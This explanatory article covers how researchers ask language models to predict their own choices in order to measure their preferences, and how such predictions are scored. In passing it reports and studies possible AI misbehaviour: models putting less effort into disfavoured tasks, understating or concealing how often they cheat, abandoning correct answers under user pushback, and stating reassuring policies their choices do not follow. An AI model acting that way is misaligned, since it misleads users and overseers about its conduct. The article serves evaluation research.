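# Asking language models to predict their own choices: how well it measures their preferences

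## Preferences, choices and predictions in language models

Self-prediction is a way of measuring what a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tends to choose. A researcher describes a situation to the model, asks what it would pick, then puts it in that situation and records what it does pick. The more common method is to give the model the options and record its choice, without asking for a prediction first. Both methods belong to a young field that studies what language models prefer, and its results already have practical uses. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) gives two examples from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic has committed to questioning each model about its retirement before withdrawing it, and it lets some models end a distressing conversation. Both practices depend on some measurement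 of what the model prefers.

### How a model comes to give an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks one token at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. This random sampling is the main reason one question can get different answers on different runs.

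A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides each token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so a low temperature exaggerates the differences between tokens and a high one reduces them. If a model that must answer "A" or "B" gives A a probability of 70 per cent and B 30 per cent at temperature 1, it gives A about 84 per cent at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the program always takes the likeliest token, so a hundred runs would almost always produce A and wouldn't show that the model leans towards A only moderately. Hung ran every prompt five times at temperature 1. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), an early self-prediction study, tested predictions against both the single answer at temperature 0 and the spread of answers at temperature 1.

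A model's context is the text it works from, which consists of the instructions, the user's messages and the model's own replies so far. A new conversation starts with an empty context, and includes nothing from an earlier conversation unless somebody copies it in. Two contexts are like two copies of the same program started separately.

Experimenters use separate contexts to keep a model's earlier answers from influencing later ones. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, warn that a model that has just endorsed a principle often keeps its next answer consistent with it, so each prompt needs a fresh session. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), a study of which traits a model would rather have, uses a new context for each comparison. Separate contexts matter even more for predictions. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, first asks a model whether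 it would refuse a request, then sends the same request in a new context. If both steps shared a context, a match between the prediction and the response might only mean that the model stuck to what it had already written.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that turn a text into probabilities. Fine-tuning therefore changes the model's answers in every later context, while a prompt affects only the context it appears in.

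### Preference in a thin sense

Whether a program can want anything is a hard philosophical question, and counting its choices does not require an answer to it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, take preference to be a disposition to choose one thing over another, precisely so as to leave aside whether models are conscious or feel pleasure. In this thin sense a model prefers writing ghost stories to converting temperatures if it picks the story in most runs and goes on doing so when someone swaps the order of the options or rewords the question. (Choices are often less steady than that.)

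Safety researchers want to measure such tendencies because a system's danger depends on them as well as on its capabilities. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that as AI systems act more on their own, the threat they pose depends increasingly on their propensities, meaning the goals and values that guide their behaviour. Wang and colleagues also worry that a model might steer conversations toward the tasks it favours or put less effort into the others. The public is interested in the results too. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, runs a website called the *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, which ranks well-known people, companies and countries by how leading models choose between them.

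Developers have a different motive, concern for the model's own welfare, in case it has any. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, states that the company remains deeply uncertain whether Claude has morally relevant experiences, but would like to understand any meaningful preferences and avoid violating them where it can. The company had models choose between pairs of realistic tasks over a 50-round tournament and computed a rating for each of 3,640 tasks. It also had models choose between a change in their own circumstances, such as the ability to end conversations, and a gain in helpfulness to users. Mythos 5.1 chose the change in its circumstances in 25 per cent of those trades.

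### Three questions about one pair of options

Hung presented eight models with fifteen outcomes, including engaging work and repetitive work, in several formats. A researcher can use quite different questions to find out which of these two a model favours. The wordings below are illustrations.

| Kind of question | Possible wording | What the researcher gets |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of value | "How much do you value engaging work compared with repetitive work?" | An opinion or a rating |
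| Direct choice | "Option A: write a one-page ghost story. Option B: convert 200 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Reply with A or B, then do that task." | A pick; over many runs, a choice rate |
| Self-prediction | "Suppose someone offered you a choice between writing a one-page ghost story and converting 200 temperatures. Which would you choose?" | A forecast, right or wrong |

No later event can show a statement of value to be false. Anthropic's interviews with Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances illustrate how little one can do with such answers. In 93.9 per cent of responses, the model added that it might be answering positively only because of its training, and in 89.8 per cent it added that its reports about itself are unreliable.

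Direct choices can be counted, so a model that picks the ghost story in 17 out of 20 runs has a choice rate of 85 per cent for that story. How much a choice means depends partly on whether it has consequences. Wang and colleagues had their models carry out the tasks they chose, an idea borrowed from experimental economics, where researchers encourage honest answers by giving them real consequences for the participants. To save money, they cut off the output for some long professional tasks after 300 tokens, but the models had no way of knowing this when they chose.

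Self-prediction also yields a pick, but the pick is about a choice in another context. That choice, called the target choice, determines whether the prediction is correct. Binder and colleagues began their questions with "Suppose you were asked the following" and then asked about a feature of the answer, such as whether it would be the more wealth-seeking of two options. A researcher can also ask for a probability. In one prompt from *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), the model is given an ethical dilemma and must state the probabilities that its "future self" will assign to two actions after reasoning step by step. In the ghost-story case, a forecast of 60 per cent would correctly identify the option chosen more often but differ from the choice rate by 25 percentage points.

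Economists have long distinguished stated preference, what people say they prefer, from revealed preference, what their choices imply. The two can conflict, as when a shopper says they care about animal welfare but buys the cheapest eggs. Gu and colleagues applied the distinction to language models. For example, they asked a model a yes-or-no question about whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then had it fill in "she" or "he" in a sentence about a nurse and another about an engineer.

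Researchers disagree about which preferences count as stated and which as revealed. *Mind the Gap* (2026) counts comparisons between abstract values as stated preferences and choices in written moral dilemmas as revealed ones. Wang and colleagues object to this sort of classification. Gu and colleagues told a model that it controlled a self-driving car about to hit five pedestrians, but Wang and colleagues argue that the model's answer did not reveal a preference because the choice was hypothetical. They also class the results of Mazeika and colleagues as stated preferences, although the prompts required the model to pick between two options. The objection seems partly fair, but it leaves more a scale than a boundary, from abstract principles through described dilemmas to tasks the model must then perform. Self-prediction is hard to place on that scale because it is a statement about a choice.

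### From forced choices to a utility scale

A forced-choice prompt permits only the listed options. Mazeika and colleagues show the model "Option A" and "Option B" and tell it to respond with the letter alone. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a similar prompt and another in which the model reasons first and ends with "Answer: A" or "Answer: B". A model with no preference between the options must still pick one, so *Mind the Gap* also tested a format that allowed "Equal Preference" and "Depends".

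Some models favour an option because of its position, and Wang and colleagues found large biases of this kind in several of the models they tested. Researchers usually correct for this by asking in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, sampled each pair ten times in each order. Replies that contain no usable choice also affect the results. The Center for AI Safety drops them, while *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) counts each as half a vote for each option. If 20 runs give 12 picks of A, 4 of B and 4 refusals, A's rate is 75 per cent when the refusals are dropped and 70 per cent when they are split.

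Hundreds of such rates are hard to read, so researchers compress them into one score per option. The Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, assumes that the worth of an option wobbles from one occasion to the next around an average μ with a spread σ, and that the chooser takes whichever option is worth more at that moment. The probability of picking x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) ),

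where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns a gap of 0 into 50 per cent and a gap of 1 into 84 per cent.

The earlier example can be extended with a third task, debugging a short program, and 20 choices within each pair. In this example, the model picks the ghost story over debugging 12 times (60 per cent), debugging over the temperature conversions 14 times (70 per cent), and the story over the conversions 16 times (80 per cent). Setting every σ² to one half keeps the arithmetic simple, because the square root then equals 1. Working backwards from these rates on the normal curve gives a gap of 0.25 between story and debugging, 0.52 between debugging and conversions, and 0.84 between story and conversions. The two smaller gaps add up to 0.77, so no three scores can match all three gaps exactly. The scores that minimise the squared errors in the gaps are 0.36 for the story, 0.09 for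 debugging and −0.46 for the conversions. They imply rates of 61, 71 and 79 per cent, close to the observed ones. Researchers often centre the scores on zero, because only the differences between them matter and adding 10 to every score would change nothing.

If the last result is reversed, so that the model picks the conversions over the story 16 times out of 20, its choices run in a circle, with the story preferred to debugging, debugging to the conversions, and the conversions to the story. A utility scale cannot represent a circle. The same procedure gives scores of −0.20 for the story, 0.09 for debugging and 0.11 for the conversions. These scores imply that the model picks the story over debugging 39 per cent of the time, debugging over the conversions 49 per cent, and the story over the conversions 38 per cent, but the actual rates were 60, 70 and 20 per cent.

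Mazeika and colleagues use the quality of the fit to test whether a model's preferences are coherent, meaning complete (for any two outcomes, the model prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). They fit scores to some pairs and use them to predict the winners of others. The scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted 92.0 per cent of those winners correctly, compared with 50.3 per cent for a simulated chooser that flipped coins. Because 500 outcomes make nearly 125,000 possible pairs, their procedure by default samples only about 9,000 and uses the fitted scores to estimate the rest.

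Many studies use a similar model, the Bradley-Terry model, which replaces the normal curve with a slightly different S-shaped one and is the basis of Elo ratings in chess. The Center for AI Safety, Anthropic, and Wang and colleagues all report Elo scores. On that scale, a lead of 600 points means the language model picks the higher-rated option about 97 per cent of the time.

### Why ask for a prediction at all

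The main argument for asking a model to predict its choices, rather than observing them, is that asking takes less time and money. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) notes that behavioural tests cover only a small fraction of the settings in which people will use a model, and that long interactions with tools and several parties are expensive to build and difficult to measure faithfully. Asking the model what it would do takes seconds. Gondil proposes that a system could ask a model beforehand whether it will refuse a request and send the uncertain cases to a human.

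Other situations are too dangerous or impossible to stage. No one will give a model control of a real power station to see whether it sabotages the station. Hung's list of outcomes includes shutdown and the deletion of a model's weights, which an experimenter can describe in a prompt but is unlikely to carry out to test the model's answer. Binder and colleagues hoped that models could truthfully report how they would behave in unusual hypothetical scenarios. But if nobody can stage a situation, nobody can check a prediction about it, so any trust in that prediction has to come from predictions about situations that people did stage. The method's central difficulty is deciding how far to extend that trust.

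Models refuse to answer some questions that ask them to choose. In Hung's experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4 per cent of the prompts and gave usable answers to only 63.3 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answered every one. Prompts that asked for an exchange rate between two outcomes drew usable answers 71.9 per cent of the time, compared with 92.3 per cent for prompts that described intensities in words. A model that refuses in one format may therefore answer in another, so researchers could also try asking it to predict its choice.

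A language model's answer about its own behaviour can be uninformative. Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, how often it would abandon a correct exam answer when a user pushed back. It predicted 0 per cent for every subject, but its measured rate varied by subject.

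## What counts as a model predicting its own choice

Llama's answer of 0 per cent was uninformative, but it counts as a self-prediction because Blandfort and Pawar could compare it with how often the model gave in to users.

To put that comparison in symbols, let M(x) be the model's response to a text x in a new context, let s be the situation, and let f be the feature of the response that interests the researcher, such as which option the model picks. If Q is the question "What would f be in your response to s?", the prediction is correct when

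M(Q) = f(M(s)).

M has to be the same model when it predicts and when it chooses. Fine-tuning changes a model's choices, and so can switching on its reasoning mode, in which it writes out a train of thought before it answers. Blandfort and Pawar therefore treat one model with reasoning on and off as two models, and never score the predictions of one against the choices of the other.

The definition rules out some questions that look similar. "Do you enjoy writing ghost stories?" doesn't describe a situation that anyone could set up. "Would you ever lie?" covers so many situations that no single choice could confirm a "no".

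### What the model has to predict

Blandfort and Pawar use one prompt for rates and another for single cases. For a rate, they describe a type of situation and ask, "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you" take the action? For a single case, they show the model the exact test question, including anything the user says later, and ask it to predict its outcome. Only the single-case prompt gives the model a specific situation to work through, because the rate prompt doesn't specify the 100 situations.

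The word "rate" is ambiguous. A rate of 60 per cent might mean that the model picks the ghost story in 60 of 100 runs of one prompt, or that it always picks the story for 60 of 100 different prompts and never for the other 40.

Researchers can also obtain a rate by asking for a single prediction many times. Binder and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked to name an animal, says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. If asked to predict the second letter of its answer, a perfectly calibrated model would say "a" 70 per cent of the time, because "a" is the second letter of both "cat" and "bat".

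Some experiments ask a model for the second letter of the animal it would name, rather than the animal itself, because a model asked what its output would be can ignore the hypothetical and simply respond to the prompt. To answer a question about a property of the output, it has to do something further with the response. This precaution is difficult to keep in preference research, where the output of interest is the choice itself. A model can answer "Which would you choose, A or B?" by simply choosing, since both call for the same letter. A researcher could instead ask whether the chosen task would involve numbers, which at least adds a step.

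Reasoning complicates the comparison, because a model may reason before the prediction, the target choice, both or neither. Binder and colleagues allowed no written reasoning before predictions, hypothesizing that basic introspection doesn't depend on it. A model that can reason first might compare the two tasks in writing, choose the story, and then report the choice it had already made as its prediction. The dilemma prompt in *Me, Myself, and π* is harder in this respect, because the model has to predict what it will conclude after later reasoning.

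Finally, a model may state a policy when the researcher wanted a forecast. "I would not blackmail anyone" could be either. A model may endorse a rule that its choices don't follow, much as people make sincere resolutions and break them. Blandfort and Pawar tested an extra instruction telling the model to say how it would actually act, not what the questioner might want to hear. Models still often answer "would you" questions with policies, and Blandfort and Pawar warn against taking "I would not" as reassurance.

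### Three routes to a correct answer

A model could predict its own choice correctly by simulating itself, recalling a description of itself, or relying on general knowledge of AI assistants.

In self-simulation, the model internally computes the response it would give and then extracts the property it was asked to predict. Binder and colleagues suggest how this might work for a sentence that begins "Near the summits of Mount". A network computes each token in a series of layers. Some layers might arrive at "Fuji", and later ones might extract its second letter, "u". All this has to happen before the model writes anything, so long responses are hard to simulate. When their models had to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or the sentiment of a film review, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Self-simulation would explain that failure,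 although Binder and colleagues did not test the mechanism directly.

A learned description is a stored fact about the model. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model can correctly call itself a transformer-based language model because its training included that statement, without inspecting anything inside itself. Such descriptions can go out of date. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, the training also changed that behaviour, so the models were partly describing their earlier versions. They suspect that fine-tuning can teach a model how often it behaves in a certain way only as a fact to look up, because no single pass through the network computes its behaviour across many contexts.

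A model can also answer by drawing on training text about AI assistants, much as it would to predict any other assistant's behaviour. It can also imitate the many human self-descriptions in its training data. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) had Google's Gemini write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini had no means of doing.

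These routes often lead to the same answer, so accuracy alone doesn't reveal which one a model took. A test case has to pull them apart. Suppose a developer trains a model on documents that describe it as a lover of fiction, then fine-tunes it on thousands of examples in which it picks routine number work over everything else. None of these examples mentions its preferences. Suppose also that most other assistants, offered a ghost story, a debugging task and 200 temperature conversions, pick the debugging. The researcher now asks the model which of the three it would choose:

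| How the model reaches its answer | Its prediction |
|---|---|
| Self-simulation | The conversions |
| Learned description of itself | The ghost story |
| General knowledge of AI assistants | Debugging |

The model's target choice is the conversions, which it can predict correctly only by self-simulation, unless the second round of training also changed how it describes itself. Because that might have happened, an answer of "ghost story" or "debugging" would be more informative than a correct one.

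### Whether the model predicts or decides

An older worry about such questions is that a person asked what they are about to choose may make the choice in answering, instead of predicting it. A worried student who says "I am going to fail this exam" is making a prediction, while a student who says it because they plan to fail on purpose is expressing an intention (the example is from *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*). The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, distinguishes the two by how the speaker would justify the statement. The speaker would support a prediction with evidence that something will happen, and an expression of intention with reasons for doing it.

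Someone could ask a language model her question, "Why?", after it predicts that it will choose to write a ghost story. "Because a story leaves more room for invention" would be a reason for choosing the story, while "Because I picked the story in 17 of 20 earlier runs" would be evidence that the model will choose it. A model in a new context has no record of earlier runs, so we would expect it to give the first kind of answer. That answer would be only weak evidence of how the model reached its prediction, because a model can give a justification that had nothing to do with how it reached its answer.

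Anscombe also imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Thompson (1998) explains in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* that when list and basket disagree, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. A researcher who scores a self-prediction treats it like the detective's list and counts any mismatch as an error in the prediction. But the model may have been stating an intention, like the shopper's list, in which case the mismatch would be an error in the choice.

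Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, similarly distinguishes theoretical questions about oneself from deliberative ones. A person answers a theoretical question, such as "What was I about to do?", by discovering something already there. They answer a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by looking at the options, rather than at themselves, and making up their mind.

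*Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price, 2019) gives the example of a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner asks whether the guest will have toast today and whether they expect to order it tomorrow. The answer about today is an order, and the guest may have to pay for the toast. The answer about tomorrow is only an expectation. A self-prediction resembles the answer about tomorrow, because it doesn't commit the model to any choice in a later context. However, the guest can remember other breakfasts. A model with nothing similar to draw on may just consider the options and make the choice now.

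Some philosophers go further and hold that people shouldn't assign probabilities to their own options while deciding between them. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) argues for this with a bet. Suppose you are choosing between red and white wine, prefer red, and can buy a bet that pays £10 if you choose red. You control the outcome, so you can profit at any price below £10 by buying the bet and choosing red. The bet's fair price is therefore £10. If your probability for an event is the fair price of such a bet divided by its prize, your probability of choosing red is 1. White is then no longer a serious possibility, and you have nothing left to decide. Levi claims only that such probabilities are useless during deliberation, not that they are incoherent, and he accepts that people can predict choices they aren't currently deliberating about.

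In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek replies that people have good evidence about choices they are still making. They know what they chose in similar situations, and they may notice a slight inclination that nobody else can detect. Someone undecided between job offers from two universities can reasonably think they are more likely to accept one if that university adds $10,000 to the salary. Hájek also rejects Levi's inference that someone who is certain they will choose rationally has ruled out every irrational option, because they may still need to work out which option is the good one.

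Hájek seems to have the stronger case in arguing that a person can hold such probabilities. Liu and Price think much of the disagreement is about words. They defend the narrower claim that deciding what to do rules out forecasting it from evidence about oneself, but they agree with Moran that a decision still gives a person knowledge of what they will do. Something similar could be true of a language model, so a "prediction" that it reaches by choosing may be very accurate.

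Such accuracy is useful to anyone who only wants to know what the model will pick, but it doesn't independently confirm the direct choice. If the model answers both prompts by comparing the same two options, the two answers share their errors. A model that favours whichever option comes first will choose the first option and also predict that it will, so the match doesn't show whether it prefers ghost stories. Hung asked models to predict a choice they were about to make, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.99 with those from forced choices, as one should expect if predicting is a form of choosing. Hung recommends treating the two formats as one.

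The worry is weaker when the question is about a rate across many situations, because the model couldn't answer it by making a single choice. Questions about a property of the choice fall somewhere in between.

### Predictions that change the choice

If the prediction and the target choice share a context, the model can read its prediction before it chooses. Let p be the predicted rate of choosing an option, and g(p) the rate at which the model chooses it after reading that prediction. The prediction is correct only if g(p) = p.

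A model that always acts consistently with what it has written, the tendency Gu and colleagues warned about, has g(p) = p for every p. All its predictions come true, so their accuracy is not useful evidence. A model with instructions to defy its own predictions might have g(p) = 1 − p. Then the only correct forecast is 50 per cent, and a plain "I will choose A" is always wrong. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the more general claim that a free agent's action may sometimes be unpredictable even to someone with full information, and even if the agent doesn't choose at random.

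With separate contexts, g is a constant. If the model picks the story 85 per cent of the time, it does so whatever it predicted elsewhere, so 85 per cent is the only correct forecast. The two steps can come in either order. In *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of cognitive tests for language models, the model first answers a factual question, then judges in a separate conversation whether it can answer that question correctly. The separation keeps traces of the answer from influencing the judgement. The answer and the judgement still aren't independent measurements, because the same weights produce both.

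### The argument for the method

The case for using self-prediction to measure preferences depends on four premises:

1. The model has information about its own tendencies.
2. The question draws on that information.
3. The answer reports the information without distortion.
4. The tendency it reports is the preference the researcher cares about.

The model may have no usable information about its tendencies, even though its weights determine them. If a model is trained on thousands of examples of its own choices and still predicts new ones no better than always guessing the most common choice, that is strong evidence that it lacks this information. Poor predictions without such training wouldn't be enough to show this, because the model might have the information but fail to use it when asked. Binder and colleagues found that training improved their models' poor predictions on short responses,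 so the earlier failures didn't show that the information was missing.

A question draws on the model's own information only if that information affects the answer. Lindsey requires a self-report to be grounded, meaning that it would change if the internal state it describes were different. An experimenter can test this by altering a model's choices without telling it and checking whether its predictions change to match. If the predictions stay the same, they weren't based on what now drives the choices. Blandfort and Pawar test this differently, by replacing "you" in the question with "capable AI agents in general". If the answers are just as accurate, the model probably wasn't using anything specific to itself.

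Researchers disagree about how direct the causal link between a model's internal state and its report should be. Comșa and Shanahan count Gemini as minimally introspective when it correctly infers its own temperature setting from the style of the text it has written. Lindsey's criteria exclude inferences from the model's own output. A model that writes out a choice and then reports it as a prediction would seem to meet Comșa and Shanahan's standard but not Lindsey's.

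Someone who only wants to forecast a model's choices doesn't need this premise if general knowledge of AI assistants gives accurate answers. But that knowledge will be misleading for unusual models, which are the ones safety researchers most want to find.

Distortion would appear as errors in one direction, such as a model regularly understating how often it cheats. If the error is constant, the order of the rates is still right, as when true rates of 20, 40 and 60 per cent come out as 5, 25 and 45. Errors alone aren't enough to tell whether a model lacks the information or withholds it, so Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a survey technique called the list experiment. Suppose a model is asked how many of four harmless things it would do, and its average answer is 2.1. If adding cheating to the list raises the average to 2.4, this implies that the model would cheat 30 per cent of the time, and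 it never has to say so directly. In their tests on six models, the rates estimated this way did not correlate with measured behaviour. This suggests ignorance more than concealment, although they acknowledge that their experiments can't fully separate the two.

A model may predict its direct choices perfectly without revealing the preference a researcher cares about, because those choices may be a poor measure of it. Researchers can check for this by measuring the same preference in a quite different way. Besides forced choices, Hung used prompts that offered a model points but attached an outcome of increasing intensity, and recorded the intensity at which the model stopped taking the points. The two methods' rankings of the outcomes were almost uncorrelated (0.01) when the intensities were numbers and weakly negatively correlated (−0.29) when they were words. Hung couldn't completely rule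 out that the verbal scale was reversed, but that wouldn't affect the numerical result. A developer deciding whether to let a model leave distressing conversations may care more about what the model would give up to leave than about which of two lettered options it picks, and the two can differ however well the model predicts its pick.

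## How a self-prediction is scored

The simplest score for self-predictions is accuracy, the share of predictions that match the target choice. Suppose a model chooses between a creative task (A) and a routine one (B), and picks A in 80 of 100 runs. Always predicting A would give 80 per cent accuracy. That score may therefore show only that the model can identify the option it usually picks.

### Accuracy and the most common answer

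Binder and colleagues compare every accuracy with a baseline, the score for always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. In their example, a model continues number sequences and has to predict whether its answer will be even. If 80 per cent of its answers are even, the baseline is 80 per cent, and they count self-prediction as a failure unless its accuracy is higher.

A model's predictions can reproduce its choice rates exactly and still score below the baseline. If the model chooses A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, and each prediction is an independent random draw at the same rates, a prediction matches a choice with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is 12 percentage points lower than if it always predicted A.

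The highest score a predictor could get depends on where the 100 runs came from. If they are repeats of one prompt, the choices differ only through random sampling, and no predictor can average more than 80 per cent. If they are single runs on 100 different pairs of tasks, differences between the tasks may explain why the model picked B in 20 of the runs, and a perfect predictor could score 100 per cent.

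Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if predictions and choices were unrelated but each kept its own proportions of A and B. Suppose that, over a large set of different pairs, the model picks A 80 per cent of the time and also predicts A 80 per cent of the time. The expected agreement is 68 per cent, as before. If 85 per cent of the predictions match, κ = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53. If the model still picks A 80 per cent of the time but always predicts A, observed and expected agreement are both 80 per cent, so kappa is 0.

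Kappa can be positive even when accuracy is below the baseline. Suppose the model predicts B for 20 of the 100 pairs and 8 of those predictions are correct. Unrelated predictions would get roughly 4 correct, so the model's predictions contain some information about when it will choose B. Its kappa is 0.25, but only 76 of its 100 predictions are correct, compared with 80 if it always predicted A. Kappa is therefore the measure to use for testing whether the model has any information about its choices, but a researcher who needs the best available forecast should compare the model's accuracy with the baseline.

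Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used kappa to avoid overstating agreement. They compared asking a model which of two sentences is grammatical with checking which one it gives the higher probability. If each method picks the grammatical sentence 90 per cent of the time and the two methods' errors are unrelated, they will still agree on 82 per cent of the pairs, but kappa will be 0.

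Refusals can change an accuracy score considerably. Binder and colleagues exclude prompts to which the model gave no usable response, but they count an unusable prediction as wrong. Under this rule, a model that answers half of the prediction questions and gets 80 per cent of those right scores 40 per cent. Before fine-tuning, their models refused about half of the prediction questions, so refusals may account for some of the weak performance at that stage.

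Training can also raise the baseline. If fine-tuning leads the model to pick A in 95 of 100 runs instead of 80, always predicting A becomes 15 points more accurate, even though the model has learned nothing about itself. Binder and colleagues checked for this by resampling their test prompts so that the model's responses were about equally varied before and after training, and their results held.

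### Probability forecasts

Accuracy makes no distinction between a forecast of 51 per cent for A and one of 99 per cent, because both name A as the likelier choice. The Brier score does. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the model picks A, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all the choices, so lower is better. For the model that picks A in 80 of 100 runs:

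- a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16
- a forecast of 1 scores 0.8 × (1 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0 − 1)² = 0.20

In general, a forecast of p for a choice rate of q has an expected score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The second term disappears when p equals q, so the true rate is the best forecast. The first term comes from the randomness of the choices, and no forecast can remove it, so 0.16 is the best possible expected score in this example.

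A bare prediction of "A" or "B" counts as a forecast of 1 or 0. If a model chooses A 80% of the time and also predicts A at random 80% of the time, its predictions score 0.32 on average. If the researcher first averages many of them into a single forecast of 0.8, the score improves to 0.16. It is therefore worth asking for the same prediction several times and scoring the average.

A model's forecasts are calibrated if the predicted events happen as often as forecast. For example, when a calibrated model gives A a probability of 0.8, it goes on to pick A in 80 per cent of those cases. A model can be calibrated without telling one pair of tasks from another. Suppose it picks A in 80 of 100 different pairs. Forecasting 0.8 for every pair is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16. Forecasting 1 for the 80 pairs in which it picks A and 0 for the other 20 is also perfectly calibrated,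 and has a Brier score of 0.

Binder and colleagues measured calibration by the mean absolute deviation. For each prompt, they drew 20 predictions and 20 actual responses. They grouped the possible answers by how often the model gave them, and compared the average predicted and actual probabilities in each group. For example, if answers with actual probabilities of 20, 50 and 80 per cent get average predictions of 35, 50 and 65 per cent, the deviations are 15, 0 and 15 points, and their mean is 10. But errors within a group can cancel out. If two answers each have an actual probability of 80 per cent and the model predicts 60 for one and 100 for the other, the average prediction is 80 and the deviation is 0.

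### Rates across situations

When a model predicts how often it will do something in several situations, a researcher can ask whether it puts the situations in the right order and whether its numbers are at the right level. Blandfort and Pawar use the Pearson correlation for the first question, and the mean absolute error and signed bias for the second. If yᵢ is the measured rate in situation i, ŷᵢ the predicted rate, C the number of situations, and ȳ and m the averages of the measured and predicted rates, then

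r = Σ(ŷᵢ − m)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(ŷᵢ − m)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²),

mean absolute error = (1/C) Σ|ŷᵢ − yᵢ|,

signed bias = (1/C) Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ).

The Spearman correlation is the same formula applied to ranks instead of rates. As an illustration, suppose a creative task competes with five different routine tasks, and the model picks it in 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40 per cent of runs. Here are four possible sets of predictions:

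| Predicted rates (%) | Pearson | Spearman | Mean absolute error | Signed bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 35, 30, 25, 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30 | −30 |
| 50, 10, 5, 2, 1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 46.4 | −46.4 |
| 60, 85, 45, 70, 40 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 14 | 0 |
| 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | undefined | undefined | 12 | 0 |

In the first set, every prediction is half the actual rate. The predictions rank the situations perfectly, and both correlations are 1, but they are 20 to 40 points too low. A researcher could use them to decide which situations to test first, but not to estimate how often the model will pick the creative task.

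The second set also has the right order, so its Spearman correlation is 1, but its uneven spacing lowers the Pearson correlation. The third set's errors cancel, so it has no overall bias, although four of its five predictions are off by 15 points or more.

The constant answer in the last row has the smallest average error in the table, but it doesn't distinguish between the situations. Its correlation is undefined because every prediction equals the average prediction, which makes the formula 0 divided by 0. Blandfort and Pawar score constant answers as zero, which affects their averages. For example, a method that gives constant answers on four of nine tests and correlates at 0.5 on the other five averages 0.28 under their rule, but 0.5 if the constant answers are left out. Their rule seems right, because a researcher who gets the same number for every situation learns nothing about how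 the situations rank.

A single correlation is also imprecise when there are few situations. Blandfort and Pawar had 7 to 33 situations for each combination of model and test. With 7, predictions unrelated to the model's behaviour would produce a correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 more than a third of the time, so they average over many combinations. To avoid picking a prompt wording that did well by chance, they also chose wordings on one set of situations and scored them on another. Choosing the best wording for each combination in hindsight would have raised the average correlation for direct self-reports by 0.07 in their smaller models.

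Hung averaged the Thurstonian utilities over all eight models, then found a correlation of 0.99 between self-predictions and forced choices. The correlation therefore compares two average rankings. It doesn't show how often a prediction matched its target choice, or whether each model anticipated how it differs from the others.

### The noise ceiling

Measured rates also contain errors. If a researcher runs each of the five choices 20 times, a true rate of 80 per cent can easily come out as 70 or 90. Even someone who predicted the five true rates exactly would therefore usually get a correlation below 1. The noise ceiling is the correlation that person could expect.

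The ceiling depends on the reliability of the measured rates, which is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between situations. In the example, the true rates have a variance of 200 squared percentage points. Measuring a rate p over n runs adds a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/n, which averages 110 with 20 runs. The reliability is therefore 200 / 310 = 0.65, and the ceiling is its square root, 0.80. The ceiling is the square root because reliability is the correlation between two noisy measurements of the same rates, whereas a perfect prediction has no noise. With 100 runs per choice the ceiling would be 0.95, and with 5 runs 0.56.

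Blandfort and Pawar also report each correlation divided by its ceiling, so a correlation of 0.4 with a ceiling of 0.8 becomes 0.5. They drop any combination of model and test with a reliability below 0.5 (a ceiling of about 0.71), because noise then accounts for more of the variation than real differences do. The rule uses only the measured behaviour, so it can't favour one way of asking over another. They estimate reliability by simulating repeat measurements from the measured rates. Those rates already include noise, so the estimates are probably somewhat too high.

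They also had to drop nine combinations in which the model never took the action under study. A prediction of 0 per cent would have been exactly right for these, but the actual rates were all zero, so there was no ranking to predict. Average error is therefore a more useful score than correlation for very well-behaved models.

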